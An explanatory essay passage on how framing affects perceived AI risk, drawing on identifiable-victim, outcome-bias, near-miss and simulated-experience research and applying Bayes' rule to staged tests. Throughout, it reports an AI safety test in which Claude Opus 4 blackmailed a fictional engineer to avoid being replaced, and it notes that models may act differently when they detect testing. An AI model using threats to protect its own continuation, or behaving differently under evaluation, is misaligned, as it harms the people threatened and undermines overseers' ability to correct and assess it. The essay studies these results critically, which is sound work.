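The familiar plot probably makes the behavior seem more likely to some readers and less likely to others, so an average could hide both reactions. To look for them, researchers could give people either a cinematic or a dry account of the same test result, then ask how likely such behavior is in ordinary use and whether the account reminded them of a film. If the cinematic account raised some likelihood estimates and lowered others, the estimates would be more spread out among its readers than among readers of the dry account, even if the two averages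 were identical.

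## Does an identifiable victim make people care more?

The blackmail story has a familiar plot, and it also has one person in trouble, an engineer who could lose his marriage. Charities often build appeals around one person because they expect donors to respond more to an individual than to a large number. When a toddler known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000. The same money might have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care.

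The economist Thomas Schelling described the difference in 1968, in an analysis of the value of preventing a death. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) quotes his remark that a particular person's death invokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion". He thought most of this disappears when the death is statistical. For example, we can be almost sure that thousands of children will die in car accidents next year, but we don't know which ones.

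The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to care more about a known victim than a statistical one. It is hard to isolate because the two differ in at least four ways. We usually have details about a known victim, which make her more vivid. The harm to her is certain, while the harm to a statistical victim is only probable. The harm has already happened, so there may be someone to blame. And she is the entire group in danger, while 100 deaths in a large country are a tiny share of the population. Jenni and Loewenstein tested these explanations in 1997 and found strong support only for the last.

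If people respond more to proportions than to totals, their reaction to a statistic about AI could depend heavily on how it is presented. A model that resorts to blackmail in 84 of 100 test runs sounds far worse than one that does so 84 times in a billion office tasks, even though only the second would have real victims.

### A victim nobody described

Any detail about a victim can affect giving for reasons other than identifiability. People who give more to a seven-year-old girl named Anna than to "a child" may just prefer to help young girls. Small and Loewenstein avoided this problem by telling people nothing about the victim.

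Students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs in a draw. Those who kept their money could share it with a student who had lost, known to them only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others decided first and drew afterwards. The first group gave $3.42 on average and the second $2.12. About the same number of people in each group gave nothing, so the difference was in how much the others gave.

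The second experiment took place in public places around Pittsburgh, including the airport. The researchers paid 234 people $5 each to complete a survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for families in need. The letter described four families on the waiting list. One version said the charity had already chosen which of them would get the next house, without saying which, and the other said it had not yet chosen. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it hadn't, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

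### Rokia

In the best-known experiments on the effect, donors learned much more about the victim. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people sitting alone at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for a short survey and gave them a letter about Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali facing severe hunger. The other gave figures, such as the number of children affected by food shortages in Malawi (more than three million). People gave $2.83 on average after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

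Half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. These participants gave an average of $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson made gifts more consistent only by reducing what people gave to Rokia.

In another of the experiments, with 159 people, some both read about Rokia and saw the figures. They gave $1.43, while those who only read about Rokia gave $2.38 and those who only saw the figures gave $1.14. Learning how many other people were hungry cut donations by 40 percent. The 84 percent figure from the blackmail test might not weaken sympathy for the engineer in the same way, because it doesn't remind readers of other people in need.

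The researchers thought sympathy explained their results, but the evidence was mixed. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia didn't report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the figures. But feelings predicted donations best among people who read about Rokia and hadn't had the lesson, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups.

### One child or eight

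Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, suspected that details about victims matter mainly when there is only one victim. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University how much they would give to save either one or eight sick children who needed a drug that cost about $300,000. Some students learned nothing more about the children, while others learned each child's age, age and name, or age and name with a picture.

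Students offered an average of 47 shekels for a single child when they had no details and 84 when they had all of them. The average for eight children stayed between 43 and 47 shekels regardless of how much the students learned. With full details, students offered nearly twice as much for one child as for that child and seven others.

Each group had only about 31 students, and some of the averages look like noise. A single child whose age was the only known detail attracted 26 shekels, less than a child with no details. Kogut and Ritov found a similar overall pattern with 112 more students, who reported the most distress when they read about one identified child. In a third study, they replicated the main finding with real donations.

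### How large is the effect across all studies?

In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05. With an effect this small, someone who had read about an identified victim would be more generous than someone who hadn't about 53 percent of the time. An experiment needs about 3,100 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Kogut and Ritov's second study had 28 people per group, so it could reliably detect only effects more than seven times as large.

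Even 0.05 may be too high. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024), Majumder, Tai and colleagues note that the three most statistically powerful studies in Lee and Feeley's collection found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalyzed the collection in 2023 and found moderate evidence that successful experiments were more likely to have been published. Correcting for this reduced the correlation to 0.002. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

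Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment and found no effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists this as the only attempt so far. The version of the appeal that people read explained essentially none of the variation in how much they gave, and at most 0.3 percent given the margin of error.

Majumder and colleagues then repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with Americans recruited online. Of the 2,003 people who completed it, they kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules set in advance. About half of those were in the four groups that matched the original study.

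| Who needed the drug | Original study, average offer | Replication, average offer |
|---|---|---|
| One child, with personal details | 53 shekels | $2.75 |
| One child, no details | 36 shekels | $2.85 |
| Eight children, with personal details | 30 shekels | $2.72 |
| Eight children, no details | 45 shekels | $2.70 |

The original gap between the first two rows was 0.62 standard deviations. In the replication it was 0.05 in the opposite direction, with a margin of error running from 0.23 in that direction to 0.13 in the expected direction. An effect as small as Lee and Feeley's could still exist, but one as large as the original is very unlikely. The details made no difference to people's distress or sympathy either.

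Participants' offers did depend on who the children were. In the other groups, participants learned that the children were American or Russian, and offered $2.94 for a single American child and $2.58 for a single Russian one.

### What is left of the effect?

The people in the replication weren't giving away real money. They only imagined that they had just earned $5, so a generous answer cost them nothing. This is one defense of the effect, but it can't fully explain the replication's result, because the donations in the study it repeated were hypothetical too.

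A better objection is that people could only offer a whole number of dollars from zero to five, whereas the Israeli students could name any amount. In one group about 36 percent chose the maximum, so some of them might have offered more if allowed. Majumder and colleagues accept that this may have made their study less sensitive. They also used slightly distorted versions of the original photographs.

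Lee and Feeley found the effect mainly when an appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the situation. Others could argue that the effect is real but limited to such appeals, but the Rokia experiment used one and failed to replicate. The fairest test would be a large repeat of that experiment with real five-dollar payments.

The most informative newer work is *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024). In five studies with 7,996 people, identifying the victims affected how people felt but not how much they donated. People also gave more when the researchers asked about their feelings before the donation rather than after it. Similarly, asking people how worried they are about AI before asking whether they support a new law could raise their support for it.

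On this evidence, naming a victim probably doesn't raise much extra money for a charity. Its effect on feelings is less clear, since Moche and colleagues found one and Majumder and colleagues didn't. Feelings matter for AI because worry is one of the reactions in question.

### Donations and perceived risk

A donor decides what to give up for someone who already needs help, while someone judging a risk thinks about what might happen later, perhaps to herself. The failed replications therefore provide little evidence about whether a story with a victim makes a danger seem greater.

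The same stories can affect perceived risk and judged probability differently. In *The narrative bias revisited*, accounts of single cases moved people's probability estimates up or down by about the same amount, but moved perceived risk only up. If this holds for AI, a story about an assistant that behaved well could make misbehavior seem less likely without making it seem less of a risk.

The number of stories made no difference as long as the share that reported the event stayed the same. People seem to have estimated a rate from the stories they read. Readers of AI news could therefore overestimate how often assistants blackmail people, because journalists don't report the cases in which no blackmail occurred.

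### The same AI risks told in two ways

Tabi Ward, Michael Noetel and colleagues tested whether reading about an identifiable victim makes people more concerned about AI. They used ChatGPT to draft short stories about several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers edited the versions to keep them similar in other respects, such as length and tone.

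The 1,794 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Concern rose whichever version people read. Some of the rise may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find, but that should have affected readers of each version about equally.

Stories about one victim raised concern by only 0.06 points more than the other version, which would be 1.5 percent of the range on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was statistically significant (p = .016), and given the number of participants it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. That is close to Lee and Feeley's average for donations before correction for publication bias. The choice of version therefore made very little difference to any given reader.

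Participants rated the stories about a single victim as more vivid. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through some other factor and a part that doesn't:

total effect (0.06) = effect through vividness (0.04) + remainder (0.02)

The remainder could easily be due to chance, so the researchers concluded that vividness accounted for the whole effect. They had also suspected that a single victim might make a risk feel more controllable, but perceived control contributed almost nothing.

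The conclusion about vividness is less certain than the effect itself. The researchers randomly assigned the stories but couldn't randomly assign how vivid each reader found them. Some readers may have rated a story as vivid because it alarmed them.

The most effective story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It described a hypothetical future attack, while the other stories came from news reports. A victim therefore doesn't have to exist for a story to raise concern. But a nerve agent is also more frightening than a biased camera, so the story may have worked despite being hypothetical. The researchers would have needed to test real and hypothetical versions of the same attack to find out what difference a real victim makes.

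More recent work suggests that what a text reports affects readers more than some features of its wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in human terms had a negligible immediate effect on readers' views, while texts that focused on risks changed those views within a single session. A journalist who writes that a model "schemed" may affect readers less through that word than by reporting the blackmail at all.

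Readers can also imagine themselves as the victim. In two studies reported in *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to imagine how a long-term policy risk might affect their own lives. One study was about science funding and the other about satellites. Both risks came to feel closer, but the effect on attitudes was less consistent. Participants mentioned their existing views more often in the science study, and science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite issue. Many people have already heard a lot about AI, so a story might make blackmail feel close without changing what they think the law should require.

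### Who is the victim in the blackmail test?

The engineer doesn't fit either of Schelling's categories, because he never existed and isn't one of an unknown number of future victims. A story can still make him as vivid as Rokia by giving him a name and an affair. But nobody can help him, so the experiments on donations don't directly apply. The hypothetical victim of the nerve agent is a closer comparison, and that story made people more concerned.

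Some readers will probably think less about the engineer than about people who could end up in his position. Unless these readers have secrets of their own to hide, they will be thinking about strangers who face a statistical risk, rather than an identifiable victim.

The model is the only participant in the test that is both real and identified. Small and Loewenstein reported in 2005 that people were angrier at wrongdoers, and punished them more, when the wrongdoers were identified, even if the identification revealed nothing meaningful about them. That finding deserves the same caution as the early work on donations. If it is right, naming Claude Opus 4 in a report could make readers angrier than writing "an AI model", whether or not the report names the engineer. But some readers may side with the model, since in the story it is about to be replaced.

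## Does it matter that the event was staged and nobody was hurt?

The engineer in Claude Opus 4's blackmail test was fictional, so nothing the model wrote could have ended a marriage. Readers who know this may take the result less seriously. Research on decisions that happened to turn out well, accidents avoided by luck, and fiction gives some idea of how large this effect might be and whether it would be a mistake.

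### One decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people think worse of a doctor's decision to operate if the patient dies, even when the doctor had good reasons for it. They asked 20 University of Pennsylvania students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

In one case, chest pain from a heart condition had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave the same decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

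Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, across the matching pairs, students rated the decision higher after a success 44 percent of the time and higher after a failure 9 percent of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they hadn't considered it, but all four had, on average, rated decisions higher after a success.

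An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision if we don't know what the decision-maker knew. If a space shuttle explodes and we know nothing else, we can reasonably suspect that someone decided badly. Baron and Hershey tried to rule out this inference by giving the students the same odds that the physician had. One patient's death was then no further evidence about whether an 8 percent risk was worth taking.

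Even an outcome that never happened can affect such ratings. In another experiment, 40 people rated the choices of a man who could have $200 for sure or an 80 percent chance of $300, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if he learned that he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he learned that he would have won it.

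The basic finding has held up well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the decision at 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was larger when the physician had made the decision than when the patient had. A randomly chosen participant who read about the physician's success would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen one who read about his failure about 78 percent of the time. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this as the only replication so far and counts it as a success.

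However, the participants in the replication disagreed with the earlier students about whether outcomes should count. Only 44 of them said that outcomes probably or definitely should not, and those 44 still gave higher ratings after a success. Most of the others said that outcomes should count, so their ratings were consistent with their own view, though decision researchers may consider that view mistaken.

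Neither experiment included people who learned nothing about the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Readers of the blackmail test are closest to that missing group, because the story has no ending in which the engineer gives in or his wife finds out. If only success changes ratings, those readers should judge the model about as leniently as if they knew its threat had failed.

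Suppose managers at two firms connect the same AI assistant to company email, and at each firm it writes an employee a blackmail threat. A spam filter catches the message at the first firm, but at the second the employee reads it and resigns. The two threats are equally good evidence about the assistant, and the managers' decisions to connect it were equally wise or foolish. A person who thinks worse of the assistant or the manager at the second firm is probably showing outcome bias.

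Nobody was hurt in the spam filter case because of luck, whereas the researchers designed the staged test so that nobody would be. They also built the situation that led to the threat. A reader who finds the test less alarming than the threat at the second firm may be reacting to the absence of a victim, which would be outcome bias. Or she may doubt that the situation would arise in a real office, which is relevant.

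### Accidents that luck prevented

The message in the spam filter is a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

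Counting a near miss as a success is a more troubling mistake than blaming a doctor for bad luck, because an organization that does so can miss a warning about a problem that hasn't yet caused serious harm.

In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't, because the situation felt less dangerous. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that feelings of risk come from associations, while estimates of probability come from applying rules, so someone could feel safer and still give the same estimate as before.

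A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin studied this in 2012, using scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. According to their abstract, quoted in the blog post *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this and encouraged people to protect themselves.

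Suppose an AI agent deletes a firm's customer records, and the firm gets them back only because a technician had happened to copy them to her laptop that morning. The manager could truthfully tell the staff either that the firm lost no data or that it would have lost everything if the technician had been on vacation. The second statement is more likely to get someone to set up proper backups.

In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind of interpretation a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. She thinks near misses mainly change the consequences people associate with an event, and so how dangerous it seems, rather than how likely they think it is.

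Traces of damage may also matter. In a hurricane experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences or about no near miss at all. The first group felt more optimistic in general, which seemed to explain part of the effect, but their willingness to take risks was no different.

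These experiments used imaginary hazards, and the evidence from real hurricanes is weaker. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida in 2019, while forecasts showed that Dorian might hit the state. The hurricane never made landfall there, and several months later the researchers questioned 255 of them again.

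Their average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4. Their estimates of the chance of a flood and the damage it would do didn't change significantly, which fits Dillon's view that near misses affect feelings more than probability estimates. But people worry more while a hurricane is approaching than they do months later, and the researchers had no measurements from before the threat. The fall may only reflect the end of the emergency, so it doesn't show that the near miss left people less worried than they were before the threat.

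Dillon also describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left home before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, those unnecessary evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave again.

A staged test isn't a near miss in the strict sense, because no real person was in danger. Luck didn't save the engineer, and he didn't almost lose his marriage. A journalist who wrote that an AI system "nearly blackmailed a man" would be using the more alarming interpretation where it doesn't apply.

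The journalist could still honestly write that the model composed the threat and tried to use it, and that the message would have reached a person if the same thing had happened in a real company's inbox. It would also be true to write, "It was only a test, and nobody got hurt." If the hurricane results carry over, readers of the second version will feel safer than readers of the first, even though both describe the same experiment.

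A staged test is better evidence than a near miss in one respect, because researchers can run their scenario hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. The firm that recovered its records has seen one accident and can't easily find out how often the agent would repeat the mistake.

### Stories labeled as fact or fiction

The company and its staff were invented, so some readers may treat the blackmail test as fiction, but that might matter less than one would expect. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) studied absorption in a story, which they call transportation, and measured it with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it."

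Researchers had people read stories, including the true account of a young girl whom a psychiatric patient stabbed to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story. In a later experiment with another story, instructions that made readers less absorbed also made them less persuaded. Labeling a story as fact or as fiction generally made no difference to readers' absorption or beliefs.

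Appel and Maleckar's *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* describes several other experiments in which stories introduced as news were no more persuasive than stories introduced as fiction. Green and Brock even told some people the story was a dream, and that made no difference either.

Appel and Maleckar then tested a stronger label, "fake", which meant that the story's author had invented the events and claimed they were true. They gave 186 people either an unrelated story or one introduced as non-fiction, fiction or a fake. The story changed beliefs under all three labels, but the gap between the effects of the non-fiction and fake versions was larger among people who enjoy thinking hard. People also became less absorbed in the fake than in the fiction, which may explain why the fake was less persuasive.

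With four groups of about 46 people each, this experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 standard deviations between any two groups. Smaller studies that find no effect of a label could therefore have missed a moderate one. Together, the experiments provide good evidence that fiction can change what people believe, but weaker evidence that a label has no effect.

A label can also affect how carefully people read. Green, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact versus fiction labeling*, gave 392 students a speech and told them either that someone had really delivered it or that it came from a drama. The students appeared to examine the arguments more critically when they thought the speech was real, but they didn't find it more persuasive. Calling something real may make it seem more important and also give people a reason to look for flaws.

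Some readers will first hear that an AI system blackmailed an engineer and learn only later that researchers staged the event. Green and Donahue (2011), in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, studied people who read a story presented as fact and then learned it was false. Readers may want to correct the beliefs they took from such a story but be unable to. A late correction could therefore leave much of the first impression in place and make readers somewhat annoyed with whoever told the story.

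The result is only partly like fiction, because a novelist decides what every character does, while the model wrote its own threat. It is therefore misleading to call the result either "fiction" or a "true story".

Besides knowing whether the engineer existed, readers need to know that the design left the model only two options, because that affects the quality of the evidence. The story of the girl in the mall has no equivalent detail, and experiments with simple labels can't show how much weight readers would give to the model's limited options. The closest evidence is the older study of the welfare recipient, whose story influenced even readers who knew that her case was unusual.

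### What disaster films did to their viewers

Films let researchers study how invented disasters affect large audiences. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, in November 1983. *Before and After The Day After* (1986), by William Adams and colleagues, compared polls taken just before and just after the broadcast and found little change in people's views, though commentators had expected the film to change public opinion. Most Americans already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, so they may have learned little from the film.

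*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming sets off a new ice age within days, seems to have had more influence. Anthony Leiserowitz found in an American survey that people who had seen the film were more concerned about global warming than people who hadn't. This is weak evidence that the film raised concern, since people who already worried about the climate may have been more likely to see it.

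For the 2006 paper *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?*, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinema audiences who saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. After the film, viewers were more worried about climate change and about other environmental risks, including radioactive waste. But they thought climate change was less likely to cause extreme events. The film's ice age may have been so implausible that it made milder predictions seem implausible too.

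A dramatic account of AI blackmail could likewise leave readers more worried and less convinced.

*The Day After Tomorrow* has two hours of images, music and deaths on a scale that no news report about an office can match, so the size of its effect is weak evidence about the blackmail test. The film's weather was also made up, so it is sensible for viewers to learn nothing about the climate from it. The blackmail test shows something Claude Opus 4 did, and readers who learn nothing about the model from it are ignoring that behavior.

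### How much do staged tests show?

People disagree about how much someone should learn from a staged event. Critics argue that scenarios with so few options are too contrived to reveal much about ordinary use, and that the threats reflect the scenario's design more than the model.

The critics' other main concern is that the model may have been role-playing, treating the planned replacement and the convenient affair as a plot to continue.

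Christopher Summerfield and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits in animals and lacked a clear theory to test. People can easily make the same mistakes with a striking transcript of a model weighing up blackmail.

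Researchers who run the tests reply that the purpose is to find failures before they do damage. A car company drives a new model into a concrete wall to learn what would happen to the passengers, not to estimate how often its customers will hit walls, and people accept the result as meaningful even though the passengers were dummies. If researchers waited for AI blackmail to happen outside a test, someone would have to be blackmailed before they could study it.

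They can also reply that a model can do harm while role-playing. If a model with access to a real inbox mistakes a real dispute for the opening of a thriller and sends a threat, the employee who receives it is no better off than if the model had not been playing a part.

The comparison with crash tests has two weaknesses, though. Engineers choose the speed and angle of a crash test using records of real collisions, and nobody has comparable records of AI blackmail to show which scenarios matter. Also, unlike a car, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better or worse than it would elsewhere.

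The two sides are partly answering different questions. A single run in which a model writes a threat disproves the claim that it never would. But the 84 percent figure doesn't predict how often models would do this in ordinary offices, and repeating the test wouldn't change that. Critics therefore go too far if they ignore the result entirely because the scenario was contrived.

Researchers could narrow the disagreement by making the original scenario gradually more ordinary and retesting the models, for example after adding alternatives or removing the affair. If the misbehavior stopped after the first small change, the critics' explanation would be more plausible. If some of it continued even in an ordinary scenario with several easy alternatives, the case for concern would be much stronger.

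### How large should the reaction be?

We can use Bayes' rule to judge whether someone has reacted too little to a staged test. Suppose a manager is wondering whether her AI assistant would misuse private emails often enough to do her firm serious harm. Before reading anything, she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would. All the numbers in this example are invented.

She first needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose a staged test would have an 80 percent chance of producing blackmail if the danger were real and a 40 percent chance if it weren't, because the scenario pushes even a fairly safe model toward blackmail. The ratio is 2. Now suppose a confirmed case at a real company would have a 30 percent chance of occurring if the danger were real and a 5 percent chance if it weren't,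 which gives a ratio of 6.

The rule works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Her old odds are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. After the staged test they are 2 to 9, and after the real case they would be 6 to 9. Converting these back to probabilities gives

staged test: 2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

real case: 6 / (6 + 9) = 40%

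The real case should raise her estimate by 30 percentage points, and the staged test should raise it by only 8. If she updates by those amounts, she has weighed the staged test correctly, but a psychologist who compared her two reactions might think she was neglecting it because it had no victim.

A weaker reaction to a staged event is a bias only if it is weaker than the evidence warrants. The manager would be underreacting if she moved from 10 to 12 percent after the staged test, but overreacting if she moved to 30 percent, even though a real case would justify 40 percent. To identify a bias, a researcher therefore needs to estimate the likelihood ratio as well as compare reactions.

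The critics and the researchers disagree mainly about that ratio, which depends partly on how long the researchers searched for a scenario that produced misbehavior. Suppose a model that is safe in ordinary use would misbehave in 10 percent of the extreme scenarios that researchers might invent, and a dangerous model would misbehave in 30 percent. If the researchers picked one scenario in advance and the model misbehaved, the ratio would be 3, and the manager should raise the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 10 to 25 percent.

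But if they tried 20 scenarios and reported only that at least one had worked, the result would be likely either way. Treating the scenarios as independent, the chance of at least one success is

safe model: 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

dangerous model: 1 − 0.7^20 ≈ 0.999

The ratio is now only about 1.14, so she should raise her estimate from 10 to about 11 percent. The report might describe the same blackmail in both cases.

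She would learn far more from the full record. If the model misbehaved in 6 of the 20 scenarios, that result would be about 22 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. If it misbehaved in only 2, the result would be about 10 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Järviniemi and colleagues disclose their unsuccessful first versions, which helps readers judge this.

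Testing more models doesn't necessarily add much evidence either. Anthropic's June 2025 study covered 16 models, but they all faced the same basic scenario. If the scenario's design would push almost any model toward blackmail, testing the sixteenth adds little to what researchers learned from the first.

A careful experiment with a published record of every run could be stronger evidence, with a higher likelihood ratio, than a poorly documented real incident, although most readers would probably find the incident more alarming. For example, a news story about AI blackmail at a company might turn out to involve an employee who wrote the threat and blamed the software.

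A smaller change in belief can also justify the same action as a larger one. Suppose the danger, if real, would cost the manager's firm an average of $15,000 a year, and she could avoid it by removing the assistant's email access, at a cost of $2,000 a year in lost time. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, the expected loss is $1,500 a year, so she should leave the access in place. If reading about the staged test raises her estimate to 18 percent, the expected loss is about $2,700, and if reading about the real case raises it to 40 percent, the expected loss is $6,000. She should remove the access in either case.

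Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating the 84 percent from the test as the chance that the danger is real. Someone who had put that chance at 10 percent would then be moving from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of more than 5 to 1. That is reasonable only if the result is about 47 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't.

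## Can taking part in a simulation stand in for experience?

Reading about the blackmail test is different from taking part in the simulation. If the manager sat at the invented company's computer, ran the scenario 20 times and watched what the model wrote each time, she would learn much as the students in Haifa learned about their gambles, by observing one outcome after another. Psychologists call this simulated experience. If it worked as well as real experience, people could find out what a harm is like, and how common it is, before anyone suffered it.

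### Drawing outcomes from a model

A simulation needs a model of the risk, which sets how often each outcome occurs. Drawing outcomes from it can be much easier than working from a description. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 80 percent of cases but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is

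(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 7.5%

When a positive test means a 7 or 8% chance of illness, many people guess a much higher figure. In a simulation, each click could show the learner one person who tested positive and whether that person was ill. After 100 clicks, the learner would typically have seen seven or eight ill people and wouldn't need a formula to estimate the chance.

Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, had people answer seven well-known probability puzzles with and without drawing simulated outcomes. In a second experiment, people interpreted a statistical analysis to make investment decisions. Even participants with little statistical training gave accurate answers after sampling, and many preferred sampling to a description. But the experience in these experiments was what Hogarth and Soyer call "kind", meaning that the outcomes people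 saw fairly represented what they were judging. People would learn the wrong answer just as efficiently from a simulation built on a wrong model.

Understanding a risk better doesn't necessarily make people more afraid of it. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley asked people to divide money between a risky fund and a risk-free one. Some read numbers, some saw a graph, some sampled possible returns, and some used a "risk tool" that combined all three. People who sampled returns, either alone or as part of the risk tool, put more money into the risky fund. Those who took more risk also tended to think a loss was less likely. Hands-on simulations may therefore not alarm people about AI, even if they help people understand the risks.

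### Opioids and vaccines

Odette Wegwarth, Ralph Hertwig and their colleagues in Germany have tested simulations on people with much more at stake. For *The Role of Simulated-Experience and Descriptive Formats on Perceiving Risks* (Wegwarth, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022), they recruited 300 patients who had taken strong opioids for chronic pain for at least three months. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a fact box, a table of benefits and harms per 100 patients. The other half pressed a play button and watched an animation of how those benefits and harms developed over time.

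The fact box taught the numbers slightly better. Patients who saw it got 59 percent of their risk estimates correct afterwards, compared with 53 percent for the animation. But nine months later, 15.3 percent of the animation group said they had stopped taking opioids, compared with 7.3 percent of the fact box group. Another 41.5 percent of the animation group and 34.1 percent of the fact box group said they had cut down. Right after seeing the information, the two groups had been about equally likely to say they were considering a change, so the animation seems to have helped people follow through.

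That is a large difference for a few minutes at a computer, but there are reasons for caution. Patients reported their own behavior, and about a fifth of them didn't answer the follow-up. The animation also showed harms building up over months, while the fact box gave figures for one point in time, so patients may have responded to the extra information. Only 15 of the 150 patients in the animation group restarted it or used its filters, so for most of them it was closer to watching a short film than to sampling outcomes.

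The same comparison with doctors gave a smaller effect. *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022) studied 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists. The two formats improved the doctors' estimates about equally. Nine months later, doctors who had seen the animation reported prescribing strong opioids to about two fewer patients in every 100 than those who had seen the fact box. The follow-up survey reminded doctors of the prescribing intentions they had stated earlier and asked them to adjust them, which may have drawn their answers toward those intentions.

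The results for pharmacists are weaker still. In *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids* (Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues, 2021), the two groups did not differ in how often they reported recommending any of four alternatives to opioids. The evidence for the animation comes from changes within each group, which were more often favorable among pharmacists who had seen it, but a significant change in one group and none in the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

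An interactive simulation about COVID-19 vaccination changed people's opinions of the vaccine more than their plans to get it. Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text*, gave 1,255 unvaccinated and undecided Germans the same facts as either text or a simulation. Opinions of the vaccine's benefits and harms improved for 32.6 percent of the simulation group and 18.0 percent of the text group. Intentions to get vaccinated rose for 19.5 percent and 15.3 percent, respectively. By chance, the simulation group had started with a lower opinion of the vaccine. The researchers adjusted for this, but people who start lower have more room to improve. The study ended right after people saw the information, so it did not measure how many got vaccinated.

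All these trials compared a simulation with a table or text, so the pictures alone may have made the difference. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) reviewed 181 studies of health graphics, only 24 of which used animation or interaction. In some of these, people spun a dial or clicked on squares to find out who had fallen ill. These simulations didn't improve knowledge, recall or the accuracy of people's sense of risk compared with still graphics, and they often left intentions unchanged. Simulations did better in some studies where the other group saw only numbers.

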